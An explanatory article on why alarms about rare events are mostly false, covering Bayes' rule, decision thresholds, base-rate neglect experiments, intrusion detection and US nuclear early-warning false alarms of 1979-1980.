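# Human review of automated alarms when real events are rare and mistakes are costly

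## Why most alarms about rare events are false

In human review of automated alarms, a person checks a machine's warnings before anyone acts on them or shortly afterwards, depending on the system. The machine screens a large stream of cases, such as satellite and radar data that might show a missile launch, card payments, claims for public benefits, uploaded pictures or conversations with an AI model. It raises an alarm when a case resembles the event its designers want to detect. The reviewer then examines the alarm and confirms it, dismisses it or passes it to somebody more senior.

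Organisations pay people to review alarms because a missed attack or fraud does damage, and a mistaken response harms someone who did nothing wrong. When real events are rare, a detector that is working properly can classify 99 cases out of 100 correctly and still be wrong in almost every alarm it raises. This happens because harmless cases outnumber real ones by so much that wrongly flagging a small percentage of them produces far more alarms than correctly flagging most of the real ones.

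### Bayes' rule in counts and in odds

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event is present. Recall is the share of real events that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* gives the names doctors use for three of these quantities: prevalence for the base rate, sensitivity for recall, and positive predictive value for precision.

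Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both seem to measure how often the system is right. Recall is the share of real events that the system flags, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. Reviewers see only alarms, so precision is the figure that describes their daily work, but vendors more often advertise recall.

Most detectors produce a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which a score becomes an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 100%. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the operator needs a better detector or more evidence.

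Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, connects these quantities. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Among N cases, N × b are real, and the detector flags N × b × r of them. The other N × (1 − b) are harmless, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Precision is the first count divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

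The same two counts can also stand as a ratio, real alarms to false ones, which gives the rule in odds:

odds after the alarm = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The first factor is the prior odds, the odds before anyone has looked at the case. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the alarm sounds for a real event than for a harmless case. The odds form is convenient because each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, as long as its errors do not share a cause with those of earlier evidence. A fact that turns up equally often in real and harmless cases has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, however vivid it is.

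An alarm is as likely to be true as false only when the numbers of true and false alarms are equal. For a rare event, this requires a false-positive rate of about b × r. If the event occurs in one case in 100,000, a false-positive rate of 1% is therefore about a thousand times too high for even odds.

### Ten million accounts

Suppose an online service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are dangerous, so the base rate is one in 100,000. Its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

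The detector flags 95 of the 100 dangerous accounts. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless accounts, or 99,999. So only 95 of the 100,094 alarms are real, which is a precision of about 0.1%, or about one in 1,054.

The detector is still useful. An alarm multiplies the probability that an account is dangerous by almost 95, and an account without an alarm has only about a one in two million chance of being dangerous. The detector clears 99% of accounts while missing 5% of the dangerous ones. But an alarm does not establish that an account is dangerous. Overall accuracy does not show how well the detector identifies dangerous accounts. It is right about 99% of accounts, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.999% of them.

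Raising recall from 95% to 100% leaves precision at 0.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it to about 0.9%. The service would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 to bring precision near one half.

So the service adds a reviewer, who confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. On average, this reviewer confirms 85.5 dangerous accounts and about 5,000 harmless ones, which raises precision to only about 1.7%. A second reviewer, equally accurate and fully independent of the first, then examines the accounts the first confirmed.

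| Stage | Dangerous accounts remaining | Harmless accounts remaining | Precision | Dangerous accounts lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% | none |
| Detector | 95 | 99,999 | 0.1% | 5 |
| First reviewer | 85.5 | 5,000 | 1.7% | 9.5 |
| Second reviewer | 77 | 250 | 24% | 8.6 |

Multiplying odds gives the same result as the table. The prior odds that an account is harmful are 1 to 99,999. An alarm from the detector multiplies them by 95 (0.95 divided by 0.01), and each reviewer's confirmation multiplies them by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05), giving final odds of roughly 1 to 3.2. Although the reviewers do well by human standards, about three out of four accounts that both of them confirm are still harmless.

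Reviewers also dismiss real cases. By the end, 23 of the 100 dangerous accounts have been missed, including 18 that set off the alarm but were dismissed by a reviewer. A third, equally accurate reviewer would raise precision to about 85% but miss nearly 8 more. A dismissal is also less reassuring than it looks, because about one in 10,000 of the accounts that the first reviewer dismisses is dangerous, ten times the rate among all accounts.

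The calculations for every reviewer after the first assume that the reviewers are independent. This means the second reviewer wrongly confirms only 5% of the harmless accounts that the first wrongly confirmed, and confirms 90% of dangerous accounts regardless of the first reviewer's verdict. Reviewers who share training and read the same case summary will tend to make the same mistakes, and then the second multiplies the odds by less than 18. If the second merely repeats the first's verdicts, the likelihood ratio is 1 and precision stays at 1.7%.

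### When a probability is high enough to act on

Acting on an alarm can be right even when precision is low. People leave buildings for fire alarms, though these are usually false. Whether to act depends on the probability p that the case is real and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Call the cost of acting against a harmless case C_wrong and the cost of failing to act on a real one C_miss, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Doing nothing goes wrong only if the case is real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

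(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

and solving for p gives the rule: act when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

The rule is to act when the odds that the case is real exceed C_wrong / C_miss, so only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| How bad is a miss, compared with a wrongful action? | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| One ninth as bad | 90% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
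| 99 times as bad | 1% |
| 999 times as bad | 0.1% |

For the ten million accounts, the rule justifies acting on the detector's alarm alone only if a miss is more than about 1,050 times as harmful as a wrongful action. The required ratio falls to about 58 after one reviewer confirms the alarm, and to about 3.2 after a second does. Review therefore lets an organisation act without assuming that a miss is vastly more harmful than a wrongful action.

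C_wrong also depends on the action. Asking a user to log in again takes an innocent person a minute. Closing the account may take away their livelihood, and a police report may do much more harm. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm. If a wrongful suspension does 1 unit, the threshold for suspending is about 1%, and an account that one reviewer has confirmed passes it at 1.7%. If a wrongful police report does 50 units, the threshold for reporting is 33%, and an account that two independent reviewers have confirmed falls short at 24%. The same evidence can justify one action and rule out another, so a system that uses a single threshold will be wrong about some of its actions.

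The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, which is seldom exactly true, since even a justified investigation takes staff and money. If acting correctly costs K, then K is subtracted from C_miss in the denominator, and the threshold rises slightly when K is small. It often matters more that C_miss should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. If the action seldom prevents anything, C_miss is small even when the event itself is terrible. These costs are still hard to measure, and the rule is most useful for showing what someone must believe about them to defend a given threshold.

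Doctors use the same reasoning. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* describes a threshold in obstetrics: below a certain probability of a successful vaginal delivery, an immediate caesarean may be the better choice. The physicians in that study overestimated the chance that several things would all go well, and this kind of error can hide the fact that a patient's probability has already fallen below the threshold. A decision based on a threshold is only as reliable as the probability estimate behind it, and people estimate badly when base rates are involved.

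### How people lose the base rate

Psychologists use the terms "base-rate neglect" and "base-rate fallacy" for the habit of ignoring the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky gave the classic demonstrations in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They attributed the habit to a shortcut they named representativeness, in which people judge how probable a category is by how closely the case resembles it.

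In one of their experiments, 114 graduate students of psychology read a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, rather mechanical man with little feeling for other people, and ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely he was to be in each. A second group ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to their typical student. A third group, which never saw the sketch, estimated how many students each field had. The likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated sizes of the fields. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities and education, a field the third group estimated to be about three times as large. The psychology students relied on the sketch even though it supposedly came from projective personality tests, and their median guess was that predictions from such tests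 are right only 23% of the time.

In a second experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate explicitly. They told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the numbers were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. The two groups can be compared without knowing how informative a description is, because both should multiply their prior odds by the same likelihood ratio. The odds in the second group should therefore be (70/30) / (30/70), or about 5.4 times the odds in the first. The average answers were 50% in the group with few engineers and 55% in the group with many, so the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2. The difference was statistically significant, so people had not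 ignored the base rate entirely, though they came close.

When participants in the experiment learned nothing about a man, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. They also read about "Dick", a married man of 30, able, motivated and well liked, whom the experimenters had designed to fit either profession equally. The median answer in both groups was then 50%. Dick's description has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should have changed nothing, but it led people to ignore the base rate. A reviewer with a thick file on a flagged account may be in much the same position. Most of what is in the file would be there for a harmless account too, yet reading it makes the two possibilities seem equally likely. This extrapolates from volunteers reading short descriptions to people doing a job, but the studies of physicians give it some support.

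In 1978, Casscells and colleagues gave physicians, house officers and students at Harvard Medical School a question about a screening test. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* prints the wording from a later repeat: a disease has a prevalence of one in 1,000, a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, and a person tests positive. What is the chance that the person has the disease? Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the answer is one in 51, or 2%. The question leaves out recall, so this answer assumes that the test finds the one sick person. Most of those who took part in 1978 overestimated the figure, according to *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* by Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014), who asked the question again more than three decades later. Of their 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical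 students, 14 gave the right answer. The most common answer was 95%, given by 27 of them, as Greenspun (2015) quotes the result in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*. That figure is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears, which is very different from the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease.

### Whether the fault lies in people or in the question

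Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, challenged the view that people are simply bad at this kind of problem. They argued that experimenters had been posing it in a form that human reasoning never had to deal with. Their example is a mammography problem from the physician David Eddy, stated here in percentages: 1% of women in screening have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. The chance of cancer after a positive result is 7.8%, but Eddy had reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put it at 70% to 80%.

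The same problem can be stated in counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagined a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 patients and remembers how many with the symptom had the disease and how many did not. She can ignore the base rate because those two counts already contain it. They used the term "natural frequencies" for counts like these, which keep the proportions in which the cases were encountered.

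To test the idea, the experimenters recruited 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule, and gave them 15 problems, each in two versions, over two sessions a week apart. The versions differed in format (probabilities or natural frequencies) and in whether the problem stated three figures or only the two that the calculation needs. The students wrote down their reasoning. An answer counted as Bayesian only if it was right to the nearest percentage point and the notes showed a valid route to it, which ruled out lucky guesses.

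| Format | Three figures stated | Two figures stated |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% Bayesian | 28% Bayesian |
| Natural frequencies | 46% Bayesian | 50% Bayesian |

The written notes also showed that some of the others did use the base rate. The most common wrong method was to multiply the base rate by recall and stop there, which leaves out the false positives. Another was to give recall itself as the answer. In a second study, with 15 students at Konstanz and 72 tasks each, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote some of the problems as percentages of a group ("80% of women with breast cancer") and others as probabilities for one person, but this made no difference. The benefit comes from whole-number counts that reflect the base rate, so a dashboard that reports "1% of harmless accounts flagged" does not provide it.

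Other experiments support the effect. Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, wrote about a dozen versions of the Harvard question, replacing its probabilities with frequencies one part at a time. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, correct answers increased as more parts were replaced. Frequencies also help physicians. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* summarises earlier work in which physicians given conditional probabilities answered correctly in about 10% of cases and often mistook recall for precision. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found 46% correct answers when physicians received frequencies.

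Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote that testing people with probabilities is like judging a pocket calculator by feeding it binary numbers, and cannot show that the mind lacks the right procedure. Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with engineers and lawyers is harder to explain this way. Its participants read the base rate as counts, 30 and 70 out of 100, and used it correctly until they were given a description of a person. But they were not told how many engineers and lawyers fit each description, so the experiment did not test natural frequencies in the full sense, and neither side's evidence fully addresses the other's claim.

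Later studies found a more modest benefit from natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which pooled many such experiments, found that 76% of participants still failed with natural frequencies, compared with about 96% with probabilities. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites the 76% figure as a sign of how much difficulty remains. That trial's introduction adds that the calculation becomes harder when a second test has to confirm the first, which is the position of a second reviewer. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers.

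That last finding bears on why frequencies help at all. *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, by Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, describes two accounts. The first is that evolution shaped minds to handle natural frequencies automatically. The second is that frequencies make it easier to see that the true alarms are a subset of all alarms, but people still have to reason out the answer. The second account looks more plausible, because a benefit confined largely to numerate people would be surprising if the handling were automatic, though one questionnaire hardly settles the question.

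Whichever side is right, it is better to show reviewers "About 95 of 100,094 accounts with this alarm are dangerous" than any set of percentages. Even then, a large share of reviewers will need someone else to do the arithmetic.

Better wording cannot correct a wrong base rate, however. Participants in the experiments were told the base rate, but at work people have to supply it themselves, and their estimates can be far off. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports how 414 family physicians in Istanbul estimated the probability of disease before any test. Their median estimate for breast cancer was 10%, where the evidence pointed to 0.2%. For colorectal cancer it was 5% against 0.06%, and for cervical cancer 5% against 0.01%. A physician who started from an estimate 50 to 500 times too high would still greatly overestimate the probability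 of disease after a positive result, even if they applied Bayes' rule correctly.

### Axelsson's intrusion detector

An early application of these numbers to an automated alarm with a human reviewer came from computer security. An intrusion detection system reads the logs of a computer network and raises an alarm when activity looks like a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) asked how low the system's false-positive rate would have to be for its alarms to be useful.

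Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users, and one security officer who probably has other duties. Such a site could produce about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and took the figure of ten from an earlier study of attacks on Sun workstations. Twenty records in a million is a base rate of 2 in 100,000, close to that of the ten million accounts.

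With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real. If recall drops to a more realistic 70%, 58% are still real. A higher false-positive rate lowers precision much more. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 the officer receives about 100 false alarms daily and at most two true ones, and precision is about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the system needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 events or lower, and that the ability to suppress false alarms limits intrusion detection more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

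The calculation is sound, but some of its inputs are guesses. Axelsson said that figures for real intrusions were hard to find. He also had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he used research on power stations and paper mills to suggest that operators would have stopped trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. A higher false alarm rate would be acceptable at a site with twenty intrusions a day, or with a more patient officer. But the required rate rises only in proportion to the base rate, so even if the true base rate were ten times the assumed one, the required rate would still be one in 10,000.

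*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version Axelsson published the next year, compared the requirement with published tests of real systems. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while some that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement. Several systems missed it by a factor of between ten and 1,000, and he estimated that between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. He suspected that even the good results overstated how well the systems worked. In the largest evaluation, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, the attacks changed between the training data and the test data. As far as he could tell, the harmless background traffic did not, so the test included no unfamiliar harmless traffic that might set off false alarms.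 The export rules of the time kept him from checking the data himself.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse. He reasoned that faster computers would write more log records, while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. The base rate would then fall, and so would the false-positive rate that a security officer could tolerate.

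## Nuclear early warning, 1960–1995: confirmation before action

The officers who watched for a nuclear attack on the United States during the Cold War never saw a real one, whereas Axelsson's security officer could expect one or two real intrusions a day. Yet by 1980 they were examining a possible threat about every four days. Missing an attack could let it destroy the country's bombers, missiles and leaders before anyone gave an order, and responding to a false alarm could start the war that the weapons were meant to deter. The system's designers therefore required confirmation from a second kind of sensor. They also split the response into steps, so that minor precautions could begin early while anything irreversible had to wait.

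The need for confirmation was clear from 1960, when a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a missile attack. Officers soon recognised the report as false. Burr (2012) recalls the episode in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, and adds that false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 remained almost unknown for many years. From 1972, NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, linked its sensors into a computer network, which created new ways for false warnings to arise.

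### From satellite to president

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms of June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), begins by describing how a warning travelled from the sensor to the president.

Satellites provided the first warning. They detected the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor and compared it with that of Soviet missiles observed earlier, so they could be expected to detect any launch almost at once. But other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signals. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the command posts with false alarms, and the senators described that balance as a continuing problem.

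Ground radars then searched for the missile itself. A radar called Pave Paws should have detected a submarine-launched missile within minutes, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) should have detected intercontinental missiles several minutes after launch. Heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, so whatever causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other. For example, the moon returned a radar echo, but it does not look like a rocket motor to a satellite. A radar detection is therefore independent evidence of an attack, and the absence of a detection is evidence against an attack, provided the missile has had time to come into view. The military calls this use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology".

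Waiting for radar confirmation took time that the defenders might not have had. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts that everyone else depended on.

Four command posts received the warnings. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The other two were at the Pentagon and its alternate site in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the results. SAC and the Pentagon could therefore check a warning of submarine-launched missiles against the original sensor data. When NORAD relayed a BMEWS warning, they could compare it with satellite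 data but not with data from the BMEWS radars.

When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts joined a conference call. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference and counted how often each took place between January 1979 and June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 |
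| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the command posts | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

The routine conferences averaged about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Some followed the detection of something harmless, and others occurred because technicians had moved or reconfigured a sensor. Of the 147 conferences about possible threats, one in 37 led to a threat assessment conference. The counts exclude warnings that arose inside the computers and communications equipment, because nobody recorded those before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year.

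These figures show that the officers dismissed a great many warnings, all correctly. But because there was no real attack, an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same record. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the officers would miss a real attack.

There is better evidence about the sensors than about the people who interpreted their alarms. Satellites can be tested on missiles launched for other reasons, and according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), American satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. But detecting a Scud does not test whether officers at four command posts would recognise a nuclear attack, agree that it was happening and tell the president in time.

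### Real objects, wrong explanations

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with a sensor that had detected something real.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Later that day, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

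Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should then have opened a more urgent call, known as NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up part of a rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. The duty officer was right to insist on more confirmation than his instructions required. Odom thought that calling Brzezinski and the president would have given them only data too uncertain for a confident decision.

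Odom also mentioned that another radar had reported a track with high confidence a few weeks earlier. That radar was also accurate, and it too was following an object falling from orbit. High confidence meant that the equipment was working and had detected a real object, but not necessarily a missile.

On the night of 14 March 1980, the warning system detected real missiles, which Soviet forces were launching from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of their training. For each missile, the system calculated a "fan", the area where it might come down, and one fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once the officers had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka. SAC had changed its forces' readiness two minutes before the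 conference began, and the president's emergency command aircraft started rolling as the call opened.

The launch that set off that alarm was real, so a second kind of sensor would only have confirmed it. The officers needed to know where the missile was going, and they found out by tracking it for a few more minutes. Checking heat sensors against radar protects against sensor errors, but it does much less to keep people from misinterpreting something that both detect correctly.

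### Test data on the live system

On 9 November 1979, the displays in Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The attack was a test scenario that had accidentally entered the live warning system. The computers automatically sent it to the other command posts, as they were designed to do with any warning.

Many accounts blame the false alarm on someone loading the wrong training tape, which Burr calls a distortion. NORAD had been testing software on its operational computers after a request for a separate test system was turned down for lack of money. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

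Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the display had every sign of an all-out attack and did not look like a local fault. SAC and the Pentagon saw the same attack on their displays, but this agreement provided no evidence of an attack because all the displays were repeating the same test data.

Independent evidence from the sensors showed that the alarm was false. Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memo that Odom forwarded through Brzezinski (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown wrote that within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had used their direct lines to the sensors and found that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and showed no submarine-launched missiles. The threat assessment conference declared the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force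 Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

According to Burr, ten fighters had already taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, with neither the president nor the defence secretary on board. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, adds that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's account is probably the better one. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, and he admitted that the other take-offs were a problem.

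The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm soon afterwards and wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply needlessly insulting. He wrote to his superiors that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing.

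### A failed chip, June 1980

The next series of alarms began on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the display at the Pentagon's alternate post briefly showed 9,000. Nobody put forces on alert. NORAD opened a technical investigation, but procedures stayed the same. The fault returned six days later.

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the count had jumped to 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, less than two minutes after the first false reading. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed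 on board.

Six minutes into the alarm, SAC's display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. At twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards another 220, all of which had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference. By then everyone on the call was convinced that the data were false. In interviews for the Senate investigation, Air Force personnel gave three reasons:

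- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The first reason was the strongest, because the sensors' direct reports did not pass through the faulty equipment. *False alarm, nuclear danger* describes assuring leaders that nobody has launched as the satellites' most important use so far. The second reason depended on what the officers expected an attack to look like. The third was valid only because this fault affected each line differently. In November a single error had reached every post in the same form, so comparing their displays would have seemed to confirm the false alarm.

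The duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, although he did not believe there was a threat. Hart and Goldwater explained that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everybody knew that nothing was happening. But he could not call the conference without also setting off precautions elsewhere. The crew of the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, but the aircraft took off anyway and stayed in the air for several hours. Burr finds the reasons for that launch mysterious, but both Brown and the senators traced it to the conference.

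The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a device that formatted NORAD's warnings and sent them to the other command posts. NORAD transmitted constantly to show that the lines were working. When there was nothing to report, it sent a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The failed chip randomly replaced some of those zeros with 2s, turning a line check into a report of 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles. NORAD's own displays received their data by another route, so its officers could not see the false warnings that their equipment was sending.

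The chip failure was therefore only part of the cause. It produced a false report of nuclear attack because the designers had used one format for test messages and real warnings and had not built in a check of outgoing messages against the data. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, also blamed faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing warnings.

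NORAD's engineers then tried to reproduce the fault by running the computers in the same configuration as before. They succeeded at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles and the Pentagon's showed six, and SAC's crews went out to start their engines again. NORAD's programmers had installed a modification to catch the error, but it didn't catch it in time. NORAD quickly declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes.

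GAO counted this alarm as a fifth threat assessment conference. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, describes the alarm as staying below that level, and both Brown and the senators agreed. Later attempts to reproduce the chip failure did not succeed. Brown reported this in July, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark next to it.

The random 2s may also help explain a famous story about the previous November. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and other writers have doubted the account. The hour and the figure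 of 2,200 fit June 1980 better than November 1979, so Brzezinski or Gates may have combined two alarms.

### Repairs to the machines and to the rules

NORAD and the Pentagon made changes after both sets of alarms.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The line check looked like an attack warning with zeros in it | NORAD adopted a separate format that reports only the state of the line |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A new display showed outgoing messages, and an alarm sounded when a real warning went out |
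| Nothing compared outgoing messages with the original data | New programs traced each message through its preparation |
| Engineers tested software on the live system | NORAD opened a separate test centre, at a cost of $16 million |
| SAC alerted its crews at any sign of attack | Under most conditions, its duty officer first compared NORAD's warning with direct sensor data |

The last change was the only one that altered when forces would move. Budura (1980) set out the new rule in a NORAD briefing paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. SAC would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning, or until direct sensor data supported it. Had this rule applied on 3 June, the crews could have stayed in their barracks, because the sensors showed nothing.

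The new rule slowed the response slightly in return for fewer false starts. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown 1980), the defence secretary explained to Carter why bombers had reacted so quickly. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air at all times, where no surprise attack could catch them. It now kept them on the ground, so it had to raise their readiness at any warning, "however unlikely" that warning might later prove. Starting engines unnecessarily did far less harm than losing the bomber force would. The Pentagon went over the interim procedures with the commands in a conference call on 13 June, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), but the details are still withheld from the version of that memo released in January 2025.

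Brown also wanted fewer false starts because, as he told Carter on 7 June, he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater had a similar concern about what could happen within a single incident. The controllers had recognised the false data well, but confusion followed while they searched for the cause. The senators asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after stray data. They also wondered whether checklists, which are useful under pressure, could cover every situation, and whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a list and using judgment. The record from 1979 and 1980 contains no answers to these questions.

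GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* records its 1985 testimony that NORAD had addressed the problems that caused the earlier alarms but that false events continued. The warning system still used incompatible computers, and its central command post was waiting for an uninterruptible power supply.

### Keeping assessment apart from response

Hart and Goldwater were also worried that responsibility for the warning system was divided. An Air Force reorganisation had put SAC in charge of managing and maintaining the sensors. A second command ran the communications, a third developed new equipment, and NORAD's commander remained responsible for the command post and for interpreting the data. The senators found no evidence that this division had caused the June alarms, but they wanted one commander to control the budget and upkeep of the whole system, and SAC was an obvious candidate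 for that role.

The senators considered whether the command that would fight a nuclear war should also decide whether one had begun. Nobody they consulted thought it should. The two decisions involve different considerations, and both would have to be made within minutes and under extreme pressure. The senators recommended keeping the two responsibilities separate, even if a single commander managed the equipment. They admitted that little or no formal study supported this, and called it an intuitive conclusion that needed more work.

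The rule for acting on an alarm gives the intuition some support, because the rule works only if fear of a mistake does not influence the estimated probability of an attack. SAC had good reason to fear losing its bombers, and therefore to start their engines on weak evidence. If SAC had also been responsible for judging whether an attack was under way, the same fear could have raised its estimate. NORAD's officers could report that they saw no missiles without also being responsible for saving the bombers.

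### Petrov's decision, 1983

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War occurred on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet Union's satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, received several such warnings (UPI, 2019) and reported them as false.

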